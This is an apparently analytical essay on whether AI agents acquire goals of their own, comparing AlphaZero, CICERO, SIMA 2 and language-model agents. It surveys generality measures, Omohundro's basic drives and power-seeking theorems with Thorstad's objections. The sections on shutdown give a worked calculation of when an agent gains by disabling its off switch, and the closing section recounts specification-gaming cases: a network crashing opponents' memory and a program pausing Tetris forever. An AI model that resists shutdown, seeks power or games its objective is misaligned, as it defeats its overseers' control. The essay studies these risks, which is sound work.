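In the same thread, Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, raises an objection that matters more for general agents. Suppose a system is very good at answering the question "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?", and someone connects it to tools and asks it the question again after every step. The system will get X despite all sorts of obstacles, so by Soares's definition it wants X. But it would pursue Y just as well if it were asked about Y instead, so it never had an aim of its own.

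Christiano objects that arguments for AI risk need a stronger kind of wanting, in which the system has an aim that people cannot replace just by typing a different instruction and that might lead it to undermine their tests. A successful long-horizon agent wants something in Soares's weak sense almost by definition, but it does not follow that the agent wants anything in the stronger sense.

The difference matters because of Soares's second claim, that the target a system ends up with may not be the one its developers trained it towards. His example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people want good food, warm nights and the admiration of friends, and they invented birth control. Soares says he gives even less argument for this claim than for his first. If an agent's aim is just whatever it was last instructed to do, the comparison with evolution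 fails.

Other people in the thread answered Christiano in two main ways. One reply quoted an earlier comment by Soares, who argued that plans cannot be separated from the thing that makes them, because the world is too chaotic for anyone to write out a full plan in advance. Even in chess, no program can list all its moves before the game, because the right move depends on the opponent's replies. Someone has to keep running the reasoner as events unfold, so the reasoner itself still needs to have the right aim. This is a good argument against relying on a system that only gives advice, but it is a weaker answer to Christiano, because asking a system for its next action a thousand times does not obviously create an aim that asking once would not.

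One of Soares's critics described a way to train an agent for a six-month project without giving it a six-month aim. A person would review each hour of its work and rate how promising it looked. The agent might then learn to take actions the reviewer would approve of, and never care about the final outcome. The critic admitted that this training might make the agent worse at the job, though it's unclear by how much.

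The other main reply conceded part of the point. A commenter who mostly shares Soares's view said that language-model agents with the right prompts do want things to some degree, and that a want is still a want if people can see and control it. On this reading, Soares claims only that wanting and long-horizon ability go together, and whether people can control the wants is a separate question. That position is sensible but milder than what Soares wrote, which was that imagining success at long tasks without more wants was imagining "a contradiction", or at least an extreme surprise. A later reviewer of the post added that an agent could want both a distant outcome and to act with integrity, and that integrity could take priority when the two conflict.

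Christiano accepts that AI systems may come to have wants of their own. He expects that a system trained to get high reward in a wide range of situations is fairly likely to end up wanting reward, or something that usually comes with it. Another critic of Soares thought current agents seemed safe in this respect because their persistence came from prompts and from software that people had designed around the model, but conceded that this would stop being true if most of their ability came from reinforcement learning. That is no longer a remote possibility. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason, and MIRI cites o1 as a model that plans more and acts more tenaciously than its predecessors.

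Researchers could test this disagreement by changing an agent's instructions but not its abilities. If Christiano's picture is right, the old aim should disappear along with the old instruction. If agents acquire aims of their own as they get better at long tasks, some tendency to pursue those aims should remain, and it should be easiest to see when they conflict with what the user asked for.

### A language model in a maze

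*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a very small experiment of roughly this kind. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that OpenAI has released for anyone to run, mazes drawn in text and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The model could see the whole maze. The mazes measured between 7 and 15 squares on each side and ranged from open floor to dense walls. There were ten mazes for every combination of size and density, and the model tried each one ten times, for a total of 3,000 attempts.

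The model did well on easy mazes and worse on hard ones. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its steps were optimal, compared with 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, and neither did swapping the start and the goal. The swap result fits Christiano's picture, because the model used the same abilities to reach the new target when the researchers moved it.

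Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its suboptimal steps went towards the key. In another maze, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with its instructions.

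The model's pull toward the key did not come from its instructions, so it is the kind of thing Soares's second claim would lead us to look for. But it barely counts as a want by his definition, and it looks more like a habit than a rival goal. When there was no door, the model ignored the useless key in most of its attempts, and nobody tested whether it would overcome obstacles to get it.

A model can fail to reach a goal it is pursuing if it represents the maze inaccurately, so the researchers also trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The best probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the goal within two steps of its true position, but it was poor at locating walls. On average, 82.5% of the model's steps were optimal for the reconstructed maze. Of the steps that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9% would have been correct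 in the reconstructed one.

That last figure suggests that many of the model's mistakes would have been sensible moves if its map of the maze had been correct. It probably overstates how many, because in an open area two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so some wrong steps will match the reconstructed maze by chance.

Other probes were used to test whether the model plans ahead. A probe predicted the model's next step correctly 41.5% of the time just before the model began to reason in text and 66.5% of the time after the reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the reasoning, predictions of the next five steps were right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time, but a fairer baseline would account for how steps in a corridor tend to repeat. These results are weak evidence of a plan beyond the next step.

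As with the probes used on AlphaZero, none of this shows that the model uses the information. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's activity at the places where their probes had read the map, its choices did not change. They could change its behaviour only by altering every layer at once, either at the description of the maze or just before the answer.

These mazes also lack the conditions that Soares thinks make a stubborn aim necessary. The model could see everything from the start, nothing unexpected happened, and even the longest routes were short compared with a working day. Arghal and colleagues let the model see the whole maze because language-model agents that could see only part of one performed poorly and often retraced their steps. It was then hard to tell whether the agents had lost track of the goal or just couldn't find the way.

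## What separates a narrow agent from a general one?

The language model in the maze was far worse at its task than AlphaZero is at chess. But the same model could also have translated a letter, whereas a trained copy of AlphaZero can only play its one game. A single scale from narrow to general combines several differences between the two systems, some of which matter more for risk than others.

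### One number for generality

The best-known attempt at a single scale comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent's policy, μ is an environment, and the sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. Each environment has its own reward, and therefore its own goal. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string needs a program about as long as the string itself.

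Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents for following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

They then apply the formula to Deep Blue, which does extremely well at chess but badly in nearly every other environment, because it can only play chess. Chess is also fairly complex, so even perfect play adds very little to an agent's score. To use invented numbers, suppose the shortest description of chess and an opponent took 2,000 bits, and that of a simple guessing game took 50. Perfect chess would add 2^(−2000) to the score. Earning just 1% of the reward in the guessing game would add 0.01 × 2^(−50), which is about 10^585 times as much.

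Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very crude learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten, the learner takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it picks one at random. They also point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

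Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore looks for a practical substitute. K also depends on the programming language used for the descriptions. Legg and Hutter admitted that a different language could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple languages. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter showed that the effect can be large. For any policy that a computer can run, even a chess program's, they constructed a language in which that policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. The language puts most of the weight on an environment that gives no further reward once the agent departs from the policy.

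Another criticism of Legg and Hutter's measure matters more for comparing AlphaZero with language-model agents. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. A week of software engineering would therefore count for very little, as chess does. The measure explains well why a perfect chess player isn't general, since skill in one environment cannot make up for failure in all the others. But it is a poor guide to whether a language-model agent is general enough to be useful or dangerous, because that depends on how the agent does in very complex environments.

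The score also depends on what we count as the agent. A trained copy of AlphaZero would score about as low as Deep Blue. But AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered three games, so a system that included the algorithm would probably score higher than any of the players it produced.

### Breadth, reach and agency

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, separate skill from breadth. Their table has six levels of performance and two columns. The narrow column is for systems that do a clearly defined task or set of tasks. The general column is for systems that do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Deep Blue and AlphaGo are at level 4 of the narrow column, which means they match at least the top 1% of skilled adults. AlphaZero and Stockfish are at level 5, above every human. The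 ChatGPT of September 2023 is in the general column at level 1, because at most tasks it was only equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. (Language models have improved so much since then that this last rating is of historical interest only.)

Morris and colleagues expect extreme risks to appear mainly at the top two levels of the general column. They think the risks of narrow systems, at any skill level, come more from how people use them. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column between narrow and general for systems that handle diverse and complex tasks in several domains.

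*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates systems from 0 to 5 on four scales, which include how much a system can change in the world, something neither version of the table measures. Autonomy is how far a system can act without human direction. Efficacy combines how much it can affect its environment with how much that environment matters to people. Goal complexity depends on whether it can break a goal into subgoals and balance them, and generality is the range of tasks it can do.

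AlphaGo scores 3 for autonomy, 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, scores 3, 3, 4 and 3 on the same measures when it has tools. The two have the same autonomy score because AlphaGo chose all its moves without help, although people had to start its games and deal with technical problems. ChatGPT-3.5, which had no tools, was far more general than AlphaGo but scores only 2 for autonomy. Waymo's driverless car scores 4, 4, 4 and 2, giving it the highest efficacy of the four systems, though it is only one step more general than AlphaGo. A narrow system can therefore do serious harm if it acts among people at speed, so AlphaGo's narrowness cannot fully explain why it is harmless.

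The efficacy scale sorts environments into simulated ones, physical ones, and "mediated" ones, in which a system affects the world only through people. It has no category for direct action through software, which is much of what language-model agents now do. An agent that deletes a company's database, for example, causes a real and possibly permanent loss without acting through a person or moving a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat Claude's environment as mainly mediated, but note that Claude can act more directly through software.

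The AI researcher Richard Ngo is interested in what would lead a system to pursue goals of its own on a large scale. He distinguishes these from the goals that designers selected the system to do well at. OpenAI Five, he suspects, was good at winning without understanding what winning was. He lists six traits that make a system more of an agent:

- Self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
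- Planning: it considers a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it chooses between them by the value of their outcomes.
- Scale: its choices take account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
- Coherence: all of it works towards the one plan it judges best.
- Flexibility: it adapts its plans when circumstances change.

Ngo treats each trait as a matter of degree and does not claim that the list is complete. AlphaZero does well on four of the six. Its search examines many continuations, prefers those with better expected results, directs the whole program towards one result, and starts again after each of the opponent's moves. But nothing in its input describes AlphaZero itself or the computer it runs on, and it considers no effects beyond the end of the game. It therefore lacks self-awareness and scale, and would need some of both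 to identify any reason to avoid being switched off.

### Five systems compared

Two more game-playing systems make the comparison harder. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes CICERO, a system built at Meta that plays a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) presents an agent of the same name that follows instructions in many different 3D video games. The table describes each system in words because a score from 0 to 5 would hide the reasons for the rating.

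| System | Range of states | Range of actions | Source of the goal | Horizon | Knowledge of its own situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (chess) | Legal chess positions | Up to 4,672 moves | The score that the rules give the final position | About 80 steps | None |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 matches with 17 characters | Orders to move, attack or use an ability | Winning, plus rewards for kills, gold and the like | About 20,000 steps, or 45 minutes of clock time | Its characters' situation in the match |
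| CICERO | Diplomacy positions, plus anything the other players write | Moves, plus messages in ordinary language | Success in the game | One game, over many rounds of talks and moves | Its position in the game, with estimates of what other players believe and intend |
| SIMA 2 | Many virtual worlds, some of them new to it | 96 keys, a mouse and text | A user's instruction, or a task from another model | Plans of several steps inside a game | Its recent screens, words and reasoning, plus a language model's general knowledge |
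| Language-model agent, 2026 | Whatever its tools can fetch | Any text, and any command its permissions allow | A user's instruction, plus any tendencies left by training | Until it declares the job finished or the budget runs out | Broad general knowledge; some models can tell a test from real use |

CICERO is the hardest case for this distinction. It plays Diplomacy, a game in which players talk in private before each round and then reveal their moves at the same time, with no rule that they keep their promises. Players need allies to do well, so a program that only calculated moves would be at a serious disadvantage. CICERO combines a language model with planning and reinforcement learning. It infers what the other players believe and intend from its conversations with them, plans its moves, and writes messages that support the plan. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored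 more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

The Diplomacy board is a bounded domain, but nobody can list in advance everything that seven players might say to each other. The MIRI staff member called chess programs safe because a person could check every possible output. That reason doesn't apply to CICERO, which could in principle write an insult or ask for someone's password.

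CICERO's messages serve its plans for the game, and its designers gave it no other objective. By this standard it is a narrow agent, even though its domain is only partly bounded. It can also affect things that its objective doesn't cover. A message that wins a province may leave the person who believed it upset after the game ends. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, this would give CICERO an efficacy of at least 2, one step above AlphaGo, because it acts on the world through people.

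SIMA 2 has much broader goals than CICERO, but it acts only in virtual worlds. DeepMind trained a small version of Google's Gemini language model on seven commercial games and three research environments, mostly using recordings of people following written instructions. The training also included non-game data so that the model would keep its ability to reason and converse. Unlike OpenAI Five, SIMA 2 sees only the screen, as a human player would.

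The team tested SIMA 2 in games it had not trained on, including a Viking survival game called ASKA and 50 tasks in Minecraft. They report that it copes well with unfamiliar games and that, across all the games tested, it comes much closer to human performance than its predecessor did. It can also learn in a new world without a human teacher. One model proposes tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another model scores the attempts, so the game's designers don't have to supply a goal or a score.

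SIMA 2 is a general agent in a modest sense, since it can pursue many goals in many environments, including new ones. Although it plays games, its range of actions does little to contain it. It acts through a keyboard and mouse, which people also use for office work, so it stays inside games because its engineers connect its output to games. AlphaZero's 4,672 outputs, by contrast, represent chess moves no matter what system they are connected to.

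### Can a narrow agent become a general one?

In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg (2020) argue that a narrow agent cannot become general by itself. They are responding to a scenario they attribute to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a specialised system becomes a general agent as a by-product of getting better at its task.

Jebari and Lundborg's argument depends on two definitions. An agent desires something if it is disposed to take whatever actions it believes are likely to bring it about. Like Soares's "wanting", this doesn't require feelings. A desire is productive to the extent that it can direct behaviour in diverse situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive. Together with the belief that there is salad nearby, it produces a desire to eat the salad. AlphaZero desires to arrange the pieces on a digital chessboard into a winning position, and this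 can only produce desires about that board. If it had the more productive desire to win chess matches, they say, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

The argument has five premises:

1. Beliefs alone never lead to action. An agent also needs desires, just as a traveller needs a destination as well as a map.
2. An agent is therefore only as general as its desires are productive.
3. The world can correct an agent's beliefs, but it cannot give the agent new desires. These must come from desires the agent already has, or from an outside influence such as a programmer or natural selection.
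4. A desire cannot produce another desire that is more productive than itself.
5. AlphaZero's desires are unproductive.

AlphaZero will therefore remain narrow however good it gets at chess, unless something outside changes it. To support the third premise, Jebari and Lundborg point out that looking out of the window can show someone that it is raining but cannot make them want rain. For the fourth, they note that the desire to win can produce a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but not the reverse.

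In his reply to Jebari and Lundborg, Ngo first objects to their vocabulary. They call AlphaZero superintelligent with regard to its own desires, but Legg and Hutter's definition requires an agent to achieve goals in general, whatever its own goals are. Otherwise, Ngo says, a rock with the goal of behaving like a rock would be superintelligent. He also prefers not to count unproductive desires as desires, though he considers this mostly a dispute about words.

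Ngo's main objection is to the third premise. If new desires come only from old ones, it is unclear where a system gets its first desire. He says a desire can arise when an agent works out that something would help it achieve what it already wants, or when a process modifies the agent itself. Before training, a network that will learn StarCraft has random weights and no desires. An optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, changes the network until it wants to win, so this desire does not come from an earlier one. In the same way, training in a complex enough environment might produce a general agent.

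Jebari and Lundborg could answer that the optimiser is an outside influence, which their premise allows. Ngo considers this boundary arbitrary, because we could equally count the network and the optimiser as one system. That system would start without general agency and might acquire it through its own workings, which Jebari and Lundborg say cannot happen. They could also insist that the combined system was a general agent from the start. But then Bostrom's example, an evolutionary search process, would also have been a general agent from the start, so his scenario would never have involved a narrow agent becoming general.

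Ngo has the stronger argument, and Jebari and Lundborg's treatment of natural selection supports it. They accept that evolution turned specialised organisms into general ones, but they class it as an outside influence and say that simulated evolution is slow and inefficient unless researchers guide it. Researchers do guide the training of neural networks, so Jebari and Lundborg's argument gives no reason to think that training cannot produce a general agent. The argument still applies to a finished system that only reasons from the desires it has, but that conclusion is not very informative because the fourth premise is close to true by definition. If one desire leads to a second, everything the second makes the agent do already counts towards the productivity of the first.

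The argument therefore depends mostly on the fifth premise, that the system's desires are unproductive to begin with. Jebari and Lundborg describe an exception, Iron Ore AI, that shows how hard this can be to check. It wants to produce pig iron from iron ore, but it has few beliefs and little intelligence, so its creators mistake it for a specialised system. As it becomes more intelligent, it learns that there is ore under people's homes and that removing the homes is the most effective way to reach it. It also realises that people will resent this, and it plans to stop them from interfering. Only its beliefs and abilities have changed since it was created, not its original desire.

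Jebari and Lundborg think nobody is likely to build Iron Ore AI by mistake. They argue that people credit machines with much broader desires than the machines have. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, seems to want a clean room but may have little more than an instruction to turn when it bumps into something. They leave a full case against the Iron Ore scenario for another occasion. One commenter on Ngo's reply complained that the argument is useless because it provides no way to tell in advance whether a system is like AlphaZero or like Iron Ore AI.

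We can tell from AlphaZero's design and training that it will stay narrow. As the forum poster argued, longer training would not turn it towards the world outside the game, because nothing in that training rewards it for doing so. Jebari and Lundborg reach the same conclusion, but their argument about desires is not the best reason for believing it.

A language model already contains a lot of information about people, towns and off switches before anyone trains it on a narrow task. If it then does only that task, it may have no broader goals or may have had no occasion to act on them. Jebari and Lundborg were also reassured by their belief that only someone who wanted a general agent would build Iron Ore AI. But companies now build general agents on purpose, and their users type in the goals.

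## Why has AlphaZero never resisted being switched off?

AlphaZero's engineers could stop the program at any time, and it never did anything to make that harder. In a well-known argument, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) claimed that a robot built to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety. AlphaZero plays better chess than any human and has done none of this, so at least one of Omohundro's premises must be false of AlphaZero. It is important to identify which one, because the same premise may be true of a more general agent.

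### The self-protective chess robot

Omohundro's (2013) argument in *Rational agents have universal drives* starts with a robot whose goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. A utility function represents this goal by assigning each outcome a number for how desirable it is. The robot acts in the world and can roughly predict the effects of its actions, including the effects on itself. It takes whichever action has the highest expected utility.

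Once someone unplugs the robot, it can't win any more games, so a future in which it is unplugged has very low utility. The robot will act to make that future less likely if doing so raises its expected utility, which makes staying plugged in an instrumental subgoal. The argument also depends on the utility function not penalizing the robot's methods. Omohundro points out that a simple chess utility function gives no negative weight to murder, so a robot that expected its roboticist to keep trying to unplug it would have a reason to kill him.

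Other subgoals follow in the same way. The robot needs computing power to run its search, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would resist anyone who tried to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them.

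Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argues that if a robot's goal is to play good chess, and being off means playing none, the robot should try to stay on. He complains that critics keep accusing him of treating machines like people, but his argument doesn't require the robot to fear death. He allows exceptions for strange goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off. *AI prediction case study 5* identifies a less obvious assumption, that AI systems will try to re-express their goals as a utility function. It also notes that some people have no desire to improve themselves in Omohundro's sense, which is evidence against his claim that nearly any intelligent system would want to.

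### When does disabling the switch pay?

Suppose an agent wins 60% of its games if people leave it on, but there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off before the game ends, which counts as not winning. If the agent ignores the switch, its chance of winning is 80% × 60% = 48%. It could instead spend some time disabling the switch, which would remove the risk but lower its chance of winning an uninterrupted game from 60% to 55%. The agent is therefore more likely to win if it disables the switch.

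If q is the chance of a switch-off, disabling the switch pays whenever

0.6 × (1 − q) < 0.55,

which means whenever q is above about 0.083. Below that, even a completely ruthless agent would leave the switch alone, because disabling it would waste more wins than it saved.

The answer also depends on how the designers score an interrupted game. If they counted it as 0.35 of a win, ignoring the switch would be worth 0.48 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.55, the same as disabling it. With a higher score, the agent would do better to ignore the switch than to disable it, and with a score above 0.6, it would do better still to get itself switched off.

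AlphaZero cannot make this comparison. Its network's input describes only the game, so neither the input nor the output changes when an engineer is about to switch it off. The search doesn't add this information, because it works out future positions from the rules of chess. In every continuation it examines, the game goes on until the rules end it, so q is in effect always zero.

AlphaZero also has no way to resist, because it can only output chess moves, and no chess move disables a switch. Even if it somehow predicted its own shutdown, it could only respond with a chess move.

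Training could not have taught AlphaZero to protect itself either. The network learns to predict the results of games, and an interrupted game has no result to learn from. Suppose engineers added "disable the switch" to the list of moves and trained only on completed games, and the agent won 60% of the completed games in which it ignored the switch and 55% of those in which it disabled it. As long as interruptions were equally likely whoever was winning, training would teach the agent to leave the switch alone. To teach it the opposite, the engineers would have to record interrupted games as losses.

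Finally, AlphaZero's objective covers only the current game, whereas Omohundro's robot tries to win as many games as it can. Even if AlphaZero knew about the switch and could reach it, being switched off between games would not make it any worse at achieving that objective.

AlphaZero's harmless record is weak evidence against Omohundro's claim, which concerns systems that can foresee being switched off and do something about it. It is better evidence against the cruder idea that great skill at pursuing an objective is enough to produce self-protection, because AlphaZero went from random play to beating Stockfish without getting any closer to recognizing that it could be switched off.

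### Can a goal apply outside its search space?

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a blog post from the European-funded research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, turns these facts about chess programs into a general objection. It first argues that the goals belong to the people who write a chess program rather than to the program itself, but it doesn't rely on this and accepts that talk of goals can be useful to designers. Its main argument is that designers define a program's goal relative to a search space, the set of possibilities the program can examine. For a chess program, that space is the game of chess. The goal has no meaning outside the game, so it is impossible "by definition" for the program to pursue it by acquiring computers or harming people. More computing power would let the program search more of the game, but nothing beyond it.

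The post concedes that if a program's options include actions outside chess, we can expect it to find the tactics Omohundro describes. For example, if someone teaches chess to a military drone that can already identify and kill combatants, it should not be surprising if the drone kills its opponent. But the post argues that this does not defend Omohundro, because it assumes the point in dispute, that the program can act outside the game.

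This concession grants most of what Omohundro needs for his argument. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defines an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to achieve it. His robot can take actions outside chess from the start, so he and the post are mostly discussing different machines. Omohundro is partly to blame for the confusion, because he told his audience that his conclusions applied to almost every sufficiently powerful AI system, including all those discussed at the conference, but did not explain how a program that only outputs chess moves would come to act in the world.

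He said that an intelligent machine would treat any barrier as a problem to solve, but he was talking about attempts to stop a system from rewriting its own code. His point doesn't apply to the limits of AlphaZero's search space, because a system can only try to get round a barrier that its predictions include, and AlphaZero's predictions include nothing beyond the board.

The post also expresses doubt that anyone could build a system with a completely general search space, because such a space would be infinite in too many ways to be manageable. This is less reassuring now that there are language-model agents, because nobody writes out a search space for them, and their possible actions include stopping a process, changing a setting or writing to the person in charge. Such an agent can still be perfectly obedient, but its designers can't rely on the argument that applies to AlphaZero.

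### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Omohundro reasoned from one robot with one goal. Later researchers tried to prove that similar subgoals follow from many different goals, a claim that Bostrom called the instrumental convergence thesis. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) imagine a universe divided into regions, in which an agent moves resources from one region to another. They prove that if the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, can strip it of resources without lasting loss, and can use those resources to do better elsewhere, then its best plan involves taking resources from that region. They admit that this will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. In their terms, AlphaZero's universe is a single chessboard, so although it is indifferent to the region where people live, it has no actions that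 could take resources from there.

The best-known result comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study what the best behaviour would look like for most goals, without assuming which goal an agent has. Each goal is a reward function, which gives every state a number. They assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and that the agent follows an optimal policy, meaning one that no other policy can beat.

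A small example illustrates the main idea. An agent can either enter a state called "off", which it can never leave, or stay on and settle permanently in state A or state B. It cares only about its average reward in the long run. Suppose the rewards for the three final states are 1, 2 and 3, in some order. "Off" has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so the agent does best to stay on in the other four. With a thousand final states, "off" would be best in one of every thousand orders.

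Turner and colleagues generalise this. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to different states. They say that "most" reward functions favour one action over another if at least as many of these reassignments favour the first action as favour the second. In this sense, agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend not to end up in any particular final state, including "off" if that is one. The result applies to agents with unlimited horizons. An agent that cared only about the next step would have no such tendency if the rewards in every state were drawn from the same distribution, because each next state would be equally likely to be the best.

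"Power" in this theory has a precise meaning, the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and V* is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect from s onwards, where γ is the discount factor, also used in OpenAI Five's training. E is the average over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer influence where it is now, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to accept whatever reward that state has. If an agent can choose between two states to stay in, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With nine states, it is 9/10.

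Power therefore measures how many useful options remain open, and it doesn't have to involve control over anyone. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If a ghost will catch the player for going left, going right is better under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's real score. This is because "game over" is a single state, while staying alive leaves thousands of others within reach.

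In chess, a player with many good continuations has more power than one with a single forced reply. Some of the subgoals that Schut and colleagues attribute to AlphaZero, such as controlling more of the board, are forms of power in this sense. But chess rewards are not typical, because they make certain final positions the best states. AlphaZero will therefore deliver checkmate even though this leaves it no options on the board. The theorem also covers only the states in the model, and in a model of chess the final states are finished games. It can apply to avoiding checkmate, but not to the computer's power supply unless someone adds that to the model.

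### Thorstad's objections

Turner and colleagues also suggest that an agent in the real world that optimised its average reward would generally stop people from deactivating it, if it could. They conjecture that agents which give great weight to the future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) raises five objections in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, arguing that results like theirs give little support to the fear that AI will permanently disempower humanity.

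The first objection is that the theorems show only that agents tend to keep some options open, which is very different from seeking so much power that humanity loses control for good. People find money useful for many of their goals, but few rob banks, because they also care about other people and the law. Thorstad points out that the theorems even allow an agent to gain power by shutting itself down, if its goals make that the best outcome.

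His second objection is that the models treat an agent as both wise and foolish. The agent is supposed to be clever enough to defeat humanity, yet the models represent its thinking with simple reinforcement learning, which leaves out most of the ways it might weigh reasons for and against shutdown. A related objection is that existing systems can already reproduce many human moral judgments, so anyone who claims that a far more capable system would ignore those judgments needs to argue for it. There may be many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her, but that does not make a reasonably decent person likely to harm her.

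Thorstad also objects that the theorems ignore the designers, since counting every possible assignment of rewards reveals little about which ones people will choose. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. In a later paper, which Thorstad quotes, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an agent, and that most of those settings would produce agents that seek power. Thorstad answers that both claims may be true, but neither follows from the theorems, so they need separate arguments.

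AlphaZero supports Thorstad's argument here, perhaps more than his own examples do. Its designers chose the states and actions as well as the reward. They left the off switch out of the states and actions, which made resistance impossible without their having to find a reward function that discouraged it. That choice was easy because chess can be described completely without mentioning computers. The designers of an agent that manages computers can't leave out the off switch so easily.

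The last objection is that some of the threats may be easy to fix. Thorstad illustrates it with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single "off" state with a large group of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep, for example. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the group. In the small case above, ten Dreamland states alongside A and B would make twelve final states. The highest reward would fall in Dreamland in ten arrangements out of twelve, so most reward functions would now favour entering Dreamland.

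Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive options. They could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much the same and value them alike. But then the number of states doesn't predict what an agent will do, so the original count doesn't predict whether it will resist shutdown either. Or they could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case designers have a simple way to make agents retire.

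This is a serious problem for anyone using the theorems to estimate how likely real agents are to resist shutdown. The number of states depends on how finely someone describes the world, and real goals are not drawn at random from the possible reassignments. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions are more likely than others. They also note that learned policies are rarely optimal and that most real tasks hide part of the state from the agent, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over.

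But Dreamland does much less damage to the argument about Omohundro's chess robot. The calculation about the switch needed only an agent that could foresee the switch-off, could prevent it without giving up too much reward, and got nothing for an interrupted game. It didn't involve counting states or considering other reward functions. Thorstad's point about bank robbers does apply to the robot, since its behaviour depends on a utility function in which only chess matters. An agent that also cared about obeying its operators might let them switch it off despite the lost wins. Whether real agents will care enough about such things depends on how people train them, and no theorem about arbitrary reward functions can settle that.

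### How the boundary of a game can leak

The argument from search spaces also has a weakness. The definition of a search space can limit which plans a program considers, but the program runs on a real computer, where its outputs may have effects that the definition leaves out.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1997 contest in a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin. Students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row, a larger version of noughts and crosses, on an infinite board. One entry was a neural network produced by simulated evolution, in which a computer repeatedly makes altered copies of the most successful networks. The network's outputs went through an exponential function, which gave it such a wide range of coordinates that it could choose a square extremely far from the rest of the game.

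Networks that opened by playing on a distant square won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. Evolution kept these networks because they won more often, although they had no information about memory or about the other programs.

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. Is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console. From a short recording of a person playing, the program infers which values in the console's memory tend to go up as the player makes progress. It then tries out different button presses in an emulator, a program that imitates the console, to find ones that raise those values. In Tetris, it reportedly stacked the blocks badly and then, just before the next block would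 have ended the game, paused the game forever.

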